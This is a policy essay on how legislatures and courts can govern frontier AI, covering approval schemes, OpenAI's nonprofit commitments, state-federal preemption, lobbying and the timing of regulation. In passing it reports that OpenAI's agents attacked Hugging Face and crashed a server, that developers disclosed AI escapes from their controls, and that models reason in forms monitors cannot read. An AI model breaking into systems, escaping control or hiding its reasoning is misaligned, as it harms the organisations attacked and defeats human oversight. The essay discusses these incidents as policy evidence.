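Even a valid subpoena doesn't guarantee useful answers. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. A legislature with few technical staff would have trouble telling which account is right, because it wouldn't know which records a developer should have.

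### Approval by Congress

LawAI proposes that Congress approve the government's most sensitive uses of AI one at a time. Congress would first list "protected use cases", which might include criminal investigations, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. Using AI in those areas would be illegal unless Congress had authorised it. The president would then submit a description of a proposed system, its safeguards, its test results and the people allowed to use it. After negotiations, Congress would vote on an ordinary bill to permit that system.

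LawAI gives the example of a system that combines data from many agencies, finds possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. Each step could be lawful, but a government could use the system against its opponents and ignore its friends, and defendants find it very hard to prove selective prosecution. No general rule would cover every such design choice. Legislators may find it easier to judge one finished proposal, much as senators judge a nominee, than to write rules in advance.

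Federal employees who deliberately broke the ban would face civil and criminal penalties, as would suppliers who deliberately helped them. A developer that wanted the contract would therefore need a product it could defend to both parties. The proposal wouldn't apply to a developer's private sales, and LawAI's list of likely uses wouldn't cover autonomous weapons abroad, one of the two uses in dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

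The most serious objection is that gridlock could block useful systems. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so a president whose party held 56 seats, as the Democrats will in the new Congress, would need four votes from the other side to deploy a system. Under present law, gridlock has the opposite effect, because the executive can go ahead unless Congress acts. Which default is better depends on whether wrongly blocking a system does more harm than wrongly allowing it. The case for blocking is strong for a system that could help a government stay in power illegally, but much weaker for software that sorts benefit claims, which the proposal would not cover.

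LawAI would also exempt testing and most narrow AI systems, and let Congress approve routine updates in advance. But the scheme has to become law first, so a president would have to sign a bill that limits the executive's freedom, or two thirds of each chamber would have to override a veto.

### The terms that two states obtained from OpenAI

Because OpenAI began as a nonprofit and state attorneys general supervise charitable assets, California and Delaware had unusual influence when the company wanted to restructure. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's initial plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The nonprofit kept control after a review that lasted more than a year. The review probably contributed to the change, although OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit from Elon Musk and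 considerable public criticism.

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what the company promised. The table compares some of the terms with what outsiders have learned since.

| Subject | What the memorandum requires | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only its mission, not investors' profits | OpenAI has not explained publicly which decisions this covers |
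| Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's committee can halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | Its chair testified that it had formally requested delays twice |
| Separate directors | Within a year, one current director besides the committee's chair serves only on the nonprofit's board | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September 2026; nine of the 11 directors serve on both boards |
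| Resources | The company supplies what the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles disagreements | Critics found no staff assigned to overseeing the company |

The rule on safety decisions is the most ambitious. OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider interests besides those of its shareholders. Boards of such companies usually decide how to weigh those interests, as a nonprofit scholar explains in The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission*. The memorandum removes that choice for safety decisions, so D, the profit lost through delay, drops out of the accounting rule. In the first example, the tests would have prevented $200 million in expected harm. Directors who ignored lost profit would compare that with the $20 million cost of the tests and whatever the public lost by waiting four weeks, and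 would probably run the tests.

Directors might not apply the rule so strictly. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. The two requested delays are some evidence against this view. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, described them during the trial of Musk's lawsuit and said nobody at the company had resisted. But outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, or why.

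The Hugging Face attack was a harder test. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test on 27 June but advised that they didn't need to stop it. The company resumed such tests three days after its agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about any of this before the attack. If the committee lacks staff to follow such events, the nonprofit's board can demand them, because it has the final word on what resources the nonprofit reasonably needs. But mostly the same directors run both organisations, so they would be making the demand of themselves.

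The attorney general has less power than the committee. He gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain major changes, such as a new mission or a change of control, so he has time to go to court. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review those changes, not to inspect a model. Senior managers must meet his office every quarter and provide timely information about operations. The memorandum sets no fines, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

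A government can't easily repeat the arrangement with other developers. A developer that was never a charity doesn't need an attorney general's approval to reorganise, so a state would have to pass a law to impose similar duties on it.

### Asking the public

In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. An assembly would suit a question such as how much catastrophic risk is acceptable, because it gives ordinary people time to understand the choice. It would be too slow to review individual models.

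Developers have tried simpler exercises. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Roughly half of the resulting rules overlapped with Anthropic's own. When the company released its Claude 3 models the next year, it reported adding a principle from the exercise, on understanding and accommodating people with disabilities. In August 2025, OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people around the world with its rules for model behaviour and changed some of the rules.

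These exercises led to some changes, but only on matters the companies were willing to open to outside input. Both concerned how a model should answer, not whether to release it. Each company decided which suggestions to adopt, and participants could not compel it to respond.

A legislature can give a citizens' assembly more force by promising to act on its advice. Ireland's parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair, which recommended in 2017 that the country liberalise its abortion law. The government held a referendum the following year, and voters approved the change. A law could require legislators to vote on an assembly's proposed limit for AI risk, or require developers to respond to the proposal publicly.

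### Washington against the states

American states have passed most of the country's frontier AI rules, and the federal government has been trying to displace them, a process called preemption. The table traces the dispute, drawing mainly on two 2026 Broadband Breakfast articles, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*.

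| Date | Measure | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | Senate vote, 99 to 1 | Removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Created a Justice Department task force to sue states; cut states with "onerous" AI laws off from some federal broadband money |
| 20 March 2026 | White House framework | Asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" |
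| 4 June 2026 | Draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Would displace state frontier safety laws for three years |
| 1 July 2026 | Proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission | Would treat laws like Colorado's as displaced where they conflict with federal rules |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Would bar new state duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
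| 19 November 2026 | Lori Trahan's revised outline of that act | Would let more protective state laws stand |

Despite the Senate vote, Republican lawmakers were again seeking support for preemption by November 2025, as Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. The executive order followed three weeks later.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made this point in response to each of the administration's moves. But the administration can make a state law harder to pass or keep. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. EPIC says the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements.

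In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed a bill covering safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader to oppose the bill, which died in the Senate. Federal pressure may not have been decisive in Colorado, because businesses had also opposed that state's law, but it seems more closely linked to the outcome in Utah.

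Uncertainty about preemption also weakens laws that Congress never preempts. If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that Congress will override Illinois's audit requirement before it starts in 2028, the developer's expected penalty for being unprepared falls by half.

### One national rule or state experiments

Matt Schruers, head of the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argues that companies need one consistent standard. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he cites laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do it. He also says inconsistent rules burden small companies most.

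His organisation estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About 94% of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on its assumption that preemption would speed up AI adoption. No independent body has produced a similar estimate.

The cost argument is fairly weak for frontier safety laws. If complying with each state's version cost a developer an extra $2 million a year, twenty states would cost $40 million, or about 0.08% of Anthropic's likely revenue in 2026. Several of these laws also exempt smaller developers from their main duties.

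A better argument for a national rule is that the risks from dangerous AI cross state borders, and the federal government has intelligence and weapons expertise that no state can match. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Voters in every state would also have a say in a national rule, whereas Texans have no say in a California law that shapes the models they use.

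The argument for letting states regulate AI is that they have acted while Congress hasn't. Fiefia calls them "laboratories of democracy" whose laws can serve as examples for a federal one. He opposes even a temporary freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI." In June, 203 lawmakers from 42 state legislatures signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

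State experiments can show whether a rule is workable and what it costs. They are a poor way to find out whether the rule prevents accidents, because developers usually release the same model everywhere. If Illinois's audits make a model safer, Californians benefit too, and no unaudited version remains for comparison.

States also vary in how well they understand the subject. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined reports from all 18 state AI committees that had published one. The reports consistently gave more attention to benefits than to risks, which they often discussed briefly and vaguely. They covered AI in general, so they are weaker evidence about the few states that have written laws on frontier AI.

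Much depends on what would replace the state laws. The 2025 moratorium would not have replaced them. Trahan's revised outline would set minimum federal standards, which Butler also favours in principle. Schruers might reply that rules above the minimum would still differ from state to state.

Courts would then have to decide which rule is more protective. Suppose a federal law gave developers 15 days to report any AI system's escape from their controls, while a state gave them 72 hours but required a report only if somebody was hurt. The state's deadline would be stricter, but its law would cover fewer incidents. Congress could reduce such disputes by requiring courts to compare the laws one provision at a time. The state's deadline would then apply when somebody was hurt, and the federal rule would apply to all other escapes.

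### Industry influence

Companies have to take part in writing AI rules because they know things that officials don't. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as industry influence that produces a policy that serves companies at the public's expense. This includes rules that are too weak and strict rules that keep out smaller competitors.

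Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts from universities, government and civil society. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies steer discussion toward some problems and away from others, or supply the measures that regulators later adopt. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy to legislators, ten mentioned influence through academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control over information. The experts worried mainly about weak or missing regulation.

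Seventeen interviews can't establish how often these methods succeed. The counts show which methods experts notice, and none of the experts came from industry. But frontier AI laws fit the pattern of agenda-setting, since they largely require companies to follow frameworks that the companies invented. This is capture only if better rules were available, and officials with little expertise of their own may have had no alternative.

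The side that wanted fewer state AI rules took a large early lead in election funding. Leading the Future, a political group funded largely by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposes a patchwork of state rules and said it had raised $125 million in 2025. By February 2026, Meta had put a reported $65 million into its own political groups. That month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards.

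Anthropic's donation may have helped balance the debate, but it also came from a developer. A candidate who owes a victory to one AI company may be slow to support a rule that the company dislikes, even if the rule would make AI safer.

Money didn't stop voters from considering the subject. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The question combined the two, so some may have been thinking of electricity bills. Despite the White House's opposition, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in June with 69.5% of the vote.

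A government can also come to depend on the industry's success without receiving donations. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The 2025 memorandum includes a promise that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California, which has little to do with protecting a charity's mission. This dependence didn't stop the state from suing OpenAI, but it could still affect how large a penalty the state seeks.

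### Expertise that developers don't control

Wei and colleagues recommend building technical capacity in government and civil society, with funding that doesn't come from the industry. Legislators could instead charge developers a compulsory fee, which developers couldn't withdraw as they could a donation. A fee of 0.1% of Anthropic's likely 2026 revenue would raise about $50 million, enough to employ 125 specialists at $400,000 each. But an agency whose budget grew with the industry's revenue might hesitate to slow the industry down. Legislators could avoid this by setting the agency's budget first and then dividing the cost among developers.

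Legislatures also need their own experts, since an executive agency may not help them question the executive. LawAI suggests a Congressional AI Research Office with separate staff for the majority and the minority, plus some shared staff. Each party would then have advisers it trusted. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, so a new office would need support from both parties to last.

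Experts also need information to examine. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, who also proposed regulatory markets, argues that governments know mostly what developers have chosen to tell them. She would require developers to register their most advanced models with a national office and disclose each model's size, training data, tests and known risks. The disclosures would be confidential, and developers wouldn't have to meet any safety standard to register.

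Business customers would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, so a developer that refused to register would lose sales. The office could also stop a dangerous model quickly by suspending its registration. Confidentiality would protect trade secrets, but the public would have to rely on the office's judgement. The registry would do more for democratic accountability if the office had to report its main findings to legislators, who could then ask why it had or hadn't acted.

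## Is the time for early intervention running out?

Even a well-informed legislature can act too late. Whether that is happening with AI depends on how expensive it is to change systems and practices already in use, how much bargaining power governments have over developers, and how willing legislators are to pass new rules. In 2025 and 2026, such changes became more expensive, but governments' bargaining power and legislators' willingness to act both seem to have grown.

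| Question | Indicator | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is change becoming costlier? | Share of Anthropic's new code that its own model writes | Low single digits before February | More than 80% in May |
| Are governments losing bargaining power? | Times the US government delayed, restricted or removed a frontier model | None widely reported | At least three |
| Is political opportunity shrinking? | Position in Congress of the party that promises AI safeguards | Minority in both chambers | Won both chambers in November |

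### The cost of changing course

Anthropic published its figures on code in June 2026. In September it added that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, which people still supervise. Help Net Security reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also needed human intervention in more than half of their successful tasks of four to eight hours.

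Developers could therefore still return to slower research with more human checking, but doing so is getting harder. If a rule required an engineer to read every change, Anthropic's staff would have to check at least four lines of Claude's code for each line a person wrote.

Models' reasoning is also becoming harder to observe. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, a senator asked Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people can't clearly interpret. He answered "minus 12 months," according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English, and Hobbhahn said they had no reliable way to monitor such systems. If Congress required readable reasoning in 2028, developers might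 have to retrain or withdraw products they could still design differently today.

The EU has postponed parts of its AI Act, which could add to the number of AI systems that are hard to change. The Act's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing between job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. Similar duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, were due a year later. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The Act mostly exempts systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly, so systems launched during the delay may never have to comply.

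The EU had a practical reason for the delay: the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. It also kept the duties on developers of general-purpose models in place. The postponement is therefore a clear sign that time for early intervention is running out for systems that make decisions about people, but a weak sign for frontier developers.

### Bargaining power

The US government gave up one source of influence over developers in 2025. The Biden administration had proposed a rule requiring companies that build the most advanced models to report regularly on their safety tests and security measures. Winter and Bullock estimated that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

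By the summer of 2026, officials were intervening directly in releases. *Locked Down*, by the AI policy writer Leicht, describes three cases: officials imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market, refused to let the company widen access to its cybersecurity model, and told OpenAI to hold back its GPT-5.6 models for a while. Leicht thinks governments can control AI more easily than they could control encryption software in the 1990s, because AI developers need large data centres, constant investment and official goodwill.

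Most of this new power belongs to the executive, and much of it is informal. Leicht argues that developers comply because they fear what the administration might do if they refused. Informal pressure may stop a dangerous release, but it gives Congress and the public no part in the decision.

The government also has more to lose from a fight with the industry. Trump regards AI as an engine of the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). When Nvidia's chief executive resigned in November after a scandal, the chipmaker lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days. Lau and colleagues report that the board reinstated him after Trump lobbied it. A president who worries about share prices can't easily threaten a large developer with a long shutdown.

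Governments' bargaining power may also be temporary. Leicht expects that models with published weights will eventually have today's most dangerous capabilities and run on ordinary computers. A government can bargain with five companies but not with everyone who has a copy of such a model. Limits on hosted models are therefore most useful while a few developers are well ahead of everyone else.

### How policy windows open and close

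In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why governments can ignore a problem for years and then act within months. He described three "streams" that mostly develop separately. In the problem stream, accidents and statistics draw attention to something going wrong. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A policy window opens when the three come together, and it helps if someone has a finished proposal ready to present as the solution.

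These windows seldom stay open for long. Legislators may feel they have dealt with the problem, or may give up after one failed attempt. Another crisis may take their attention, or the people who cared may leave office. If nobody has a workable proposal ready, the window may close before anyone can write one.

American drug law shows how quickly a prepared proposal can become law after a disaster. A bill to replace the weak 1906 law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In the autumn of 1937, a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and President Roosevelt signed a new law the following June. In July 1962, a newspaper reported how narrowly the United States had avoided the sale of thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects abroad. Congress already had a drug bill, and President Kennedy signed a stronger version less than three months later.

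### What followed the attack on Hugging Face

Congress already had a proposal to consider when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The sponsors of the draft federal AI law from June introduced the FRONTIER Act within two weeks of the attack. In September, senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate demands for information, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

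At the hearing on 30 September, Republican senator Josh Hawley asked why developers shouldn't simply pay for the damage their systems cause. He said Sam Altman had declined an invitation to testify. The day before, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI, asking a California court to bar the company and its agents from entering other organisations' computers without permission. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit," Liu reports.

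The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, also sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The attack may not have prompted this investigation, which Axios reports began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Either way, subpoenas to two leading developers are a sign that the government has an opening to intervene, because the commission can use them without waiting for a new AI law.

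Congress has since received more proposals. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills that would let victims sue when AI agents break into computers and a third that would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. More than two dozen House members have joined a new cross-party group on AI safety, which plans to assess the causes of future incidents for Congress.

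None of this had produced a federal safety law by early December, almost five months after the attack. Advisers on a White House task force met in November to discuss how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks by AI systems, but the administration announced no mandatory reporting, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*. Congress took about eight months to act after the poisonings of 1937. At that pace, it would pass a law this time around March 2027.

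The attack also hurt a company, whereas the medicine in 1937 killed children. Anger may fade sooner when nobody has died. But OpenAI and other developers disclosed further escapes after July, so attention hasn't depended on a single event.

### The November elections

Kingdon distinguished policy windows that open without warning, as after an accident, from those that open on a known date, as after an election. The November 2026 elections gave the Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The new Congress sits for two years from January 2027, so its members have much longer to write a law than they would after a single incident.

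Many voters wanted something done about AI. In a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast". NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two thirds of voters in an exit poll thought AI would do society more harm than good, and that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, though electricity bills may explain some of those city votes.

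The effect of campaign money is harder to judge. Public First, which Anthropic supports, said it spent more than $63 million, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future, on the other side, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, but many of those winners had safe seats. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI groups lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Because White combined the two industries' spending, the result doesn't show how much AI money alone achieved.

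Money may have mattered more in one primary. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law. He lost in June, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. But the fight also mobilised people who wanted stricter rules, and OpenAI's president withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after the company's employees protested.

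Even with majorities in both chambers, the Democrats need four Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and Trump, who called fears about AI "a hoax" in September, can veto what passes. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

State governments may move sooner. Democrats won six more governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. A developer that sells nationwide often has to account for the rules of the strictest large state, so the elections could change its incentives even if Congress passes nothing.

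### Rules that came late

The history of other dangerous products suggests that late action on AI could still be useful, although people who want early action sometimes imply otherwise. Several of the delays in acting on those products did great harm, however.

| Rule | Delay | Trigger | Cost of the delay | What made change possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug safety law, 1938 | 5 years after the first reform bill | Deaths from a poisonous medicine in 1937 | More than 100 deaths | A bill already before Congress |
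| US drug effectiveness law, 1962 | Nearly 3 years after Senate hearings began | Thalidomide | Patients kept buying drugs that didn't work | A bill already before Congress, and power to review old drugs |
| US car safety law, 1966 | About 13 years after Cornell University began studying crash injuries | Ralph Nader's book on unsafe cars, and General Motors' investigation of him | Part of a toll that reached about 50,000 deaths a year | Drivers replaced old cars with new ones that met the standards |
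| US limits on lead in petrol, 1973 | 48 years after scientists' public warnings | Pollution rules that required exhaust devices which lead would ruin | Lasting damage to children's brains | Refiners could raise petrol's quality in other ways |
| International limits on CFCs, 1987 | 13 years after chemists' first warning | Discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole | Damage to the ozone layer that will last for decades | Few manufacturers, and substitutes they could sell |

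The 1962 drug law shows that a government can impose new requirements on products it has already allowed. The law required proof that drugs work, including those approved since 1938. Experts reviewed more than 3,000 products, and by 1984 the government had judged about 1,000 of them ineffective. But the process took two decades, and many patients used ineffective drugs during that time.

Car safety was easier to improve, because the government could set standards for new cars and let the old ones wear out. Charles Kahane of the US road safety agency estimated that safety equipment saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012 (*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies and Associated Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, 2015). Manufacturers introduced some of this equipment voluntarily, so the standards account for only part of that total. The agency has estimated that its standards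 added about $840 to the cost of an average car of the 2001 model year.

Lead is the worst case in the table. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923. *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that lead from petrol lowered Americans' IQ by a total of 824 million points. Removing the lead stopped new damage but couldn't restore what people had lost. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021.

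CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, also keep doing harm after production stops, because they stay in the air for decades. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover around 2066. AI models with published weights can likewise keep doing harm after their developers withdraw them, because copies remain.

Developers replace hosted AI models within months, much faster than people replace cars, so a safety standard for new models could reach most users within a year or two. Restoring lost expertise would take longer.

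These examples may make late action look better than it is, since each one ended with a successful rule. Britain's inefficient coal wagons stayed in use for decades because there was no such rule. In the drug and car cases, society could also absorb the harm before legislating. Waiting for harm to prompt AI legislation would be terrible if the first catastrophe killed a million people.

Laws that follow a scandal can also be badly designed. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 drug law cut the flow of new drugs by more than half, though other researchers dispute how much of that fall the law caused. Leicht cites as a warning the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the September 2001 attacks and which gave the executive broad surveillance powers.

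### Acting now

Supporters of early rules disagree about how strict they should be. Nat Purser, who works for a nonprofit that promotes AI audits, wants every frontier developer to be audited. A new group called Irreplaceable wants to halt frontier development, partly to give Congress time to write good laws. Both think there have already been warnings and companies can't supervise themselves.

Hobbhahn told the senators that the recent incidents were "our warning shots" and that "next time, we may not be so lucky." At the same hearing, law professor Paul Ohm said existing negligence and consumer protection laws might apply to the attack on Hugging Face, but that courts would issue many confusing decisions. He wanted Congress to consider strict liability when an AI agent kills or injures someone or damages critical infrastructure.

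The usual objection is competition with China. Joni Ernst, a Republican senator, said that China wouldn't pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China, which restricts the internet so heavily, would release uncontrolled AI agents into its economy. He may be right about agents inside China, but that doesn't mean China would slow its research.

### Waiting for evidence

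Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues for what he calls permissionless innovation, in which people are free to develop and sell new technologies unless someone can show that they do serious harm. Governments would enforce existing laws and encourage voluntary standards. In his view, policy based on worst-case fears prevents benefits that nobody can foresee, and societies are good at adapting to problems as they appear.

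Winter and Bullock disagree with this position but offer good evidence for it. They argue that excessive regulation of nuclear power probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution from other fuels. They also cite a 1992 US law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They think the argument fails if AI becomes as militarily important as nuclear weapons, since hardly anyone would leave nuclear weapons to the market. Thierer's approach works best for harms that are small, visible and reversible.

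There are also political arguments for waiting. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) argued that the first AI safety bills targeted technology that did not yet exist, such as models that could escape their users or help with large cyberattacks. He accepted that the risks were real. But in his view, supporters had to describe frightening futures to win attention, so they lost credibility when evidence suggested that the biological risks of the time were limited. The bills would also have imposed immediate costs for benefits nobody could yet see, which helped opponents organise. He thought advocates should have focused on founding expert public bodies, which meet less resistance.

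California's experience is evidence against part of this argument. Its governor vetoed the ambitious SB 1047 in 2024 but signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, has since won a seat in Congress. The failed bill may have helped its successor by making the subject familiar, a process Kingdon called softening up. Leicht could reply that SB 53 demands much less than SB 1047 did.

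Leicht also said his argument would be weaker if dangerous abilities arrived suddenly, without smaller accidents first. After the attack on Hugging Face, he called for Congress to pass at least a modest law soon, because he thought waiting for a better bill would concentrate too much power in the executive branch. The models that the first bills anticipated now exist, so much of the original case for delay no longer holds.

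### Building the capacity to act later

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality" because AI may change society as much as the industrial revolution did, perhaps within ten years. Since nobody knows which rules that would require, they want governments to prepare for now rather than regulate heavily. Under their proposal, governments would require reports, audits and whistleblower protection, pay for expert staff and model testing, and help developers protect their models from theft. A reserve of private-sector experts could advise officials in an emergency.

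They argue that such preparation can't wait for proof of danger, because recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to share information take years. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times as much money as the United States gives its counterpart, CAISI, but they consider even Britain's funding far too little.

The "radical" part is their claim that governments should spend an almost unlimited amount on this work. They would accept even a 95% chance of wasting the money, given what is at stake. The arithmetic doesn't always support this. Suppose a programme costs $1 billion a year and has a 5% chance of cutting the yearly risk of a $13 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. Its expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.001 × $13 trillion, or $650 million, which is less than it costs. If it could cut the risk by a full percentage point, the expected benefit would be $6.5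 billion. The strategy justifies a large budget, but governments still have to compare programmes.

Critics might also fear that a government with more power to regulate will use it badly. Winter and Bullock reply that reporting duties and expert staff are harder to abuse than emergency powers, which they deliberately left out of their proposals. They don't say exactly what should end the period of preparation.

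### Triggers, expiry dates and reviews

A legislature can pass a rule now that takes effect only if a stated event occurs, or one that ends on a set date unless legislators renew it. Both designs reduce the harm from a mistake, but they suit different dangers.

Suppose a safety duty costs developers $0.5 billion a year and prevents all harm from a technology that has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, the danger becomes obvious after two years, and the technology then does $2 billion of harm a year. The table compares each of four policies with having no rule, over ten years. The last column adds a $30 billion accident that a dangerous technology would cause in the first two years.

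| Policy | Expected net benefit, gradual harm | Expected net benefit, early accident as well |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent duty from the start | −$1.8 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Wait for evidence, then take three years to pass a law | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Duty that starts when the danger becomes obvious | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Duty from the start that expires after two years unless the danger is real | $1.4 billion | $7.4 billion |

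The trigger does best if harm grows gradually, because nobody pays for the duty until it is needed and the government avoids three years of lawmaking. If the first accident could be very large, an expiring rule that starts immediately does better. This assumes that legislators renew the duty whenever the danger is real. If gridlock prevented half of those renewals, the expiring rule would be worth $1.2 billion less in both columns.

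A trigger works only if people can tell whether it has occurred. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk." This standard could cover dangers nobody has thought of, but it depends on one official's judgement. An event such as a model entering another organisation's computers without permission is easier to verify. Someone other than the developer should decide whether it has happened, because a developer that would have to stop work has a reason to deny it.

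Numerical thresholds can go out of date. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after its veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for the base model it was built on apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency, overseen by elected officials, define which models a law covers. This makes the definition easier to update, but gives unelected staff more power.

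Developers also need to know when they must comply. In 2025 the European Commission proposed starting the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems once technical standards and other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as final deadlines. Lawmakers instead made those dates the fixed start dates. Companies can plan for fixed dates more easily, but the duties cannot start sooner even if the standards are finished early.

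Expiry dates have not always made legislators reconsider a rule. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the PATRIOT Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. A useful law can also lapse through neglect. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about threats. According to IBTimes UK, it was due to lapse in early December 2026, after Congress extended it for only a few months.

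Which parts of a law expire determines who benefits if Congress can't agree. June's draft federal law would have preempted the states for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). That expiry date would have favoured the states, because they could regulate again if Congress did nothing more. If a safety duty expired after three years, an industry that disliked it would only need to block renewal to be free of it.

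A review clause avoids this problem by keeping the rule in force while experts reconsider it. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, though legislators don't have to adopt them. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on CFCs, required scientific and economic reviews at least every four years. Its first version would only have halved the use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As the evidence grew and substitutes became available, governments agreed in 1990 to end production of these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 the richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996.
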